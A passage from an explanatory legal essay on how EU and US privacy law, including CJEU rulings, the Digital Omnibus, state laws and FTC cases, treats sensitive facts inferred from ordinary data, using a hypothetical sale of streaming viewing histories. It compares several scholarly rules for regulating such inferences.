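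The Court said that it did, because a reader who sees the names of both partners can deduce something about the sex life or sexual orientation of each. The word "revealing" fits data from which a fact can be learned through "comparison or deduction". The GDPR defines data concerning health as data that reveal information about someone's health, so "concerning" need not imply a closer link than "revealing". Reading the two words differently would also protect political opinions more broadly than sexual orientation, for no good reason. Article 9 exists to protect people from the serious interference with their fundamental rights that processing such data can cause, and a narrow reading would defeat that purpose. The Court separately held that putting partners' names on the open internet went further than was strictly necessary to prevent conflicts of interest.

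### Visits to websites and orders from a pharmacy

In July 2023 the Court applied the same reading to records of behaviour. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps unless the users consented. In case C-252/21, the Court held that Meta processes sensitive data if it links an account to visits that reveal a fact covered by Article 9, such as visits to a gay dating site. This applies even if the revealed information is wrong or Meta didn't intend to learn it. If a company collects a batch of data together and can't separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole batch when any item is sensitive.

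Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent to process their orders. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders allowed only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health, since people also buy medicine for others. The Court disagreed and held that a name, an address and a choice of medicine are health data even if the medicine is only probably meant for the customer.

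After these rulings, the streaming service can't defend the sale by saying that it never tried to find out who is gay, or that most of a buyer's guesses would be wrong. But the Court hasn't said how strongly data must point to an attribute before Article 9 applies. A partner's name is close to proof, while a film might only raise the probability of an attribute from 4% to 8%. If any deduction counted, Article 9 would cover nearly every record of behaviour, and a judge probably wouldn't go that far. The case for applying Article 9 is much stronger for full histories than for any single title, because the people the classifier flags have the attribute at ten times the base rate.

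### When a record without a name is personal data

Article 9 applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The streaming service might argue that its buyer receives only numbers. Replacing names with codes while keeping the key is called pseudonymisation. The Court considered it in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could link the codes to the people. Some of these people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.

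The Court held that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a particular holder depends on the means that holder could reasonably use to identify the people. The SRB could identify them itself, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU bodies, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

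The streaming service keeps the key, so the histories remain personal data for the service. It must tell subscribers about the buyer and have a legal basis for the sale. The auditor's first test helps to determine whether the histories are also personal data for the buyer. If eight titles single out 95% of records and some subscribers discuss films in public under their own names, the buyer may well have reasonable means of identifying those subscribers.

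### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. A leaked draft would have undone much of the ruling on the spouse's name. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, only data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute would have kept the stricter protection, and characteristics inferred through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, described a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one employee visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the employer could have recorded the inferred health condition and used it in promotion decisions.

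The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

The published proposal changed the definition of personal data to depend on whether a specific entity could identify someone, partly in response to *EDPS v SRB*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A draft circulated among the member states in February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise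 proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

The debate then moved to a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), Germany asked in June for a clearer statement that data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The Czech government feared that companies would misuse one paragraph of the draft by setting up artificial chains of data holders. For example, the streaming service in its sale could send histories to one company and customer details to another, so that neither could identify anyone. A third company could then identify people by buying from both.

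Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). It would also let companies train AI models on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", but people would have the right to object. The Commission had proposed a narrow exception for sensitive data left over in the data used to develop AI (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). The member states' version also allows some use of sensitive data for AI training, with added safeguards.

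None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). They have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the rules for cookies, according to *Ranking*, published by the privacy campaign group noyb. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. A company deciding in December 2026 must therefore follow Article 9 as the Court has interpreted it.

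### Inferences under American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but about twenty states have passed their own. Most of these laws list sensitive types of data, and several have provisions on inference.

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must show people who ask the inferences it holds about them, even those it generated itself. The company doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind them if that is a trade secret. The act also lets people limit the use of their sensitive information, but only if the company collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them.

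Colorado's 2023 privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" and generally require consent for them. Under the rules, location data are not necessarily sensitive, but become so when a company uses them to infer someone's religious beliefs from a visit to a mosque. The same applies to web browsing data used to infer sexual orientation. A limited exception covers inferences that a company deletes within 24 hours and doesn't share.

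Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" based on purchases. The same purchases are not health data if the retailer doesn't use them to link a customer to a health condition.

The EU rule depends mainly on what someone could learn from the data, while these state rules depend mostly on what the company does with the data. The state rules are easier for companies to apply, since a shop needn't treat every receipt as a medical record. But because the streaming service doesn't infer anyone's sexuality, it could sell the histories without triggering Colorado's rule, and only a buyer who used the classifier would need consent. State laws also generally exempt data that nobody can reasonably link to a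 person. California's exemption is narrower because it also excludes data that someone could reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer.

The Video Privacy Protection Act, the federal law cited in the Netflix lawsuit, covers viewing histories directly, but only if they identify a person. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about when a history does that. In 2016 one held that a device number and location could be enough if the company could foresee that the recipient would identify the viewer. Others have asked whether an ordinary person could identify the viewer from the disclosed information. Under that test, the Act probably wouldn't cover the streaming service's file, because identifying viewers from it takes a matching algorithm that an ordinary person wouldn't run.

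### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in 2024 it repeatedly used this power against companies that sold records of people's movements and browsing.

- **Avast** sold security software that was meant to protect people from tracking, while a subsidiary sold their browsing histories to more than 100 companies. The FTC said the histories could reveal religious beliefs, health concerns and political leanings, and that Avast had not made them properly anonymous. Avast paid $16.5 million and accepted a ban on selling browsing data for advertising.
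- **X-Mode**, a location data broker, accepted the FTC's first ban on selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship.
- **InMarket** had sorted people into almost 2,000 advertising groups, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". It agreed to stop selling precise location data.
- **Gravy Analytics** had sold inferences about health decisions, political activities and religious views drawn from people's locations. The FTC treated the sale of those inferences as an unfair practice in itself.

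FTC staff summed up the first three cases as "Browsing and location data are sensitive. Full stop." This effectively adds two types to the list. The cases settled, so no court ruled in them on whether the agency's reading is right, and the settlements bind only the companies that signed them.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the Gravy Analytics case. Andrew Ferguson supported the charge of selling precise locations without valid consent, but not the charge about inferences. He argued that the FTC Act does not limit the conclusions someone may draw from data they obtained lawfully. Ferguson became the agency's chairman in January 2025, so the streaming service can't assume that the FTC will keep treating inference as a separate offence. The Avast case is still a serious warning for the service, because Avast also replaced names with numbers and sold detailed histories.

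### Widening the list of types

Since the law leaves gaps, the service needs its own rule, and scholars and regulators have proposed several. The simplest is to keep the list of sensitive data and add any data found to reveal sensitive facts, as FTC staff did with browsing and location. A company can then see in advance which data need consent, and an inspector can check whether it asked. The method has also worked before. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that lawmakers kept using data categories despite fears of a "dossier society" when governments computerised their records in the 1970s and 1980s, and of digital surveillance in the 2000s.

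If the service adds viewing histories to its list, it must ask subscribers for explicit consent before selling them, and many would refuse. But the list covers a type of data however it is used, so the service would also need consent to recommend the next episode. People who face many such requests tend to agree without reading them. The list also keeps growing, since there is an equally good case for adding playlists, shopping baskets and friend lists. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call reclassifying data a "stopgap" that improved inference will outpace. This is a fair criticism if the list is the only protection, though a stopgap that protects two million people for some years is still worth having.

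### Regulating harm and risk

The legal scholar Daniel Solove would drop the list of sensitive categories. In *Data Is What Data Does*, he argues that the categories are arbitrary and that inference makes it impossible to separate sensitive data from other data. Article 9, for example, leaves out financial data and location, which can be as damaging as trade union membership. He would have the law focus on how people use data and how much harm or risk that use creates.

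Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet's *What If Everything Reveals Everything?* (2016) had raised a similar difficulty by considering a world in which "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual". In such a world, the law would have no basis for treating health data more strictly than film ratings, since anyone who had either could infer the other.

A rule based on harm suits the streaming case in one respect, because the danger depends heavily on who buys the data. A film studio that wants to know when viewers abandon a series has little reason to identify anyone. A data broker that sells to employers, or to a government that prosecutes gay people, could ruin lives with the same file. The rule would allow the service to supply the studio under a strict contract and require it to refuse the broker. It would also cover the 12,000 people who are wrongly labelled, whom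 a list of true sensitive facts tends to leave out.

Under a harm rule, someone must estimate the harm before it happens, and estimates can differ widely. The two estimates of the re-identification risk in the Heritage Health Prize data differed about fifteenfold. Applied to two million subscribers, the lower one means 16,800 people would be re-identified and the higher one means 250,000. The service would probably make the estimate itself, and it earns money only if it finds the risk acceptable. The victims can rarely correct the estimate later, because someone who loses a job offer seldom learns that a purchased viewing history was the reason. A harm rule must therefore require an outside assessor and, by default, prohibit sales to buyers whose plans are unknown.

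### Privacy nihilism and the case for keeping types

Engelmann and Nissenbaum oppose what they call "privacy nihilism", the decision to abandon data types in privacy theory and law because AI can supposedly infer everything from everything. They argue that many of the most striking demonstrations of such inference suffer from conceptual overfitting and are too weak a reason for lawmakers to discard a tool they have used for decades.

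They are right that "everything from everything" does not accurately describe current research. Playlists revealed little or nothing about some personality traits, and Likes added nothing to income predictions for an observer who already knew enough about a person. If data differ in what they reveal, it makes sense for a rule to distinguish between them.

The label "nihilism" fits Solove badly, however, because he gives up categories but wants strict rules on harmful uses. His argument also requires only that many ordinary records reveal many sensitive facts well enough to hurt people, not that everything reveals everything. The tests with Likes, friends and text support this weaker claim.

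Engelmann and Nissenbaum would keep the data type as one of the five parameters of contextual integrity and judge each flow by whether it serves the purposes of its setting. They point out that American health privacy law already works this way, specifying which professionals may receive which kinds of health information and what they may do with it afterwards. When a company acts in a role like a lawyer's or teacher's, regulators could hold it to the duties of that role. Data brokers have long built files on individuals from public records, and the face-search company Clearview AI has defended its collection by saying that the data were publicly available. This common excuse describes the data but leaves out the recipient and the conditions of the flow, which are also among the five parameters.

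Subscribers' viewing histories go to the service so that it can help them choose and play films. The sale sends the same information to an advertising company without the subscribers' agreement. The United States has an unusually clear norm against this. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The list was unremarkable, but Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the following year. People evidently thought a video shop shouldn't hand over such a list, whatever was on it.

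Other flows have no such history. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede in a footnote that norms don't cover every possible flow, so the theory may give no answer. Its answer also depends on the purposes of the social setting, which Nissenbaum admits are often the setting's most contested feature. For example, the subscribers and shareholders of a free, ad-funded streaming service may sincerely disagree about what it is for.

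Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla, in *Regulatory CI*, try to make the approach workable for a regulator. They would represent each information flow in a model of who sends what to whom, what each party gains, and which social good is at stake. Regulators would then keep revising the model by assessing new kinds of flow, monitoring known ones (for example by tracing which outside companies receive data from popular apps), and checking whether existing tools such as consent notices still work.

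Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data on 87 million Facebook users without consent and used it for political advertising. The social good at stake was voters' political autonomy. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure such a good well, that regulators often lack the expertise and resources to track data flows, and that the FTC would need new powers. For now, a company can describe a sale using the five parameters more easily than it can use them to prove the sale is acceptable.

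### Restricting data by origin

Benthall developed a more mechanical rule, Origin Privacy, with Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta. It builds on laws that restrict information by its source, like the American rule on psychotherapy notes. Under this rule, a system's designer controls information, and anything computed from it, according to where the information came from.

To apply the rule, the service marks its viewing log as a protected source. It then checks whether changing what one subscriber watched, with everything else held fixed, would change the file delivered to the buyer. If it would, information has flowed from the log to the buyer, and the service must block the delivery unless a stated exception permits it. Renaming a column or replacing a history with a score does not change this result, because the file still depends on the log.

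This rule forbids the sale, and nobody needs to estimate an AUC or predict what the buyer could infer. None of the earlier rules quite gives the service a definite answer. The rule would also cover a company that promised to sell "insights" instead of histories.

The strict rule can easily forbid too much, though. The number of people who watched a film last week also depends on the log, so the rule would stop the service from publishing a list of its most popular titles. The service would need an exception for totals, for instance if it adds enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. The rule also covers only the sources it names, so it wouldn't stop a buyer from predicting the same subscribers' sexual orientation from shopping data.

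### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people many rights over the data they hand over, but weak ones over the conclusions companies draw from it. The right they propose would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that feed into important decisions and that invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to verify.

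Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. To apply this rule, a regulator could use many of the checks in an audit, such as asking who supplied the labels and whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

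Suppose an insurer bought the viewing histories, identified the subscribers and used the classifier to set premiums. It would struggle to explain why the films someone watches are a proper basis for judging their sexuality, or why their sexuality matters to the premium. The classifier would also be wrong about 60% of the people it flagged, which would count against the insurer. The two explanations are important because a rule that tested only accuracy would favor the most invasive models.

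The right gives people much less protection against the sale. The service draws no inference, so it has nothing to justify. The buyer may be in another country, and people can't challenge an inference they never hear about. If the buyer keeps the records nameless, it can't notify the people in them. The proposal therefore works best against an insurer, bank or employer that must deal with people openly, and worst against a data broker.

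### The five rules applied to the viewing histories

The rules agree about the sale more than you would expect from their authors' disputes. They differ more if the service keeps the histories but predicts who is gay to target advertisements.

| Rule | Selling the histories | Predicting orientation in-house for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Widened list of types | Only with explicit consent | Only with explicit consent |
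| Harm and risk | Refuse unknown buyers; perhaps allow a studio under a strict contract | Depends on who could see the advertisements and what they would give away |
| Types as one of five parameters | Refuse, since it breaks the norm for viewing records | Probably refuse, since subscribers share their history to get films |
| Origin | Refuse, except for protected totals | Allow, unless the rule also covers internal use |
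| Reasonable inferences | No direct limit on the seller | Justify beforehand if it counts as high-risk, and let subscribers object |

The in-house use is harder to judge because nothing leaves the company, but it can still expose people. For example, a family that shares a television may notice that one member's profile keeps showing advertisements for gay dating apps. An origin rule designed to stop exports would not cover this case, which requires a rule based on the consequences or on the inference itself.

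The service needs more than one rule. When selling data, it can apply the origin rule, which is easy to enforce at that point and doesn't require predicting what buyers might learn, and release only protected totals. For its own predictions, it should require a written justification before anyone trains the model, and treat a predicted sexual orientation as strictly as a stated one. If the film studio needs detailed histories, the service can let it study consenting subscribers' records on the service's own system. Before doing so, it should have someone who doesn't profit from the deal estimate the harm.
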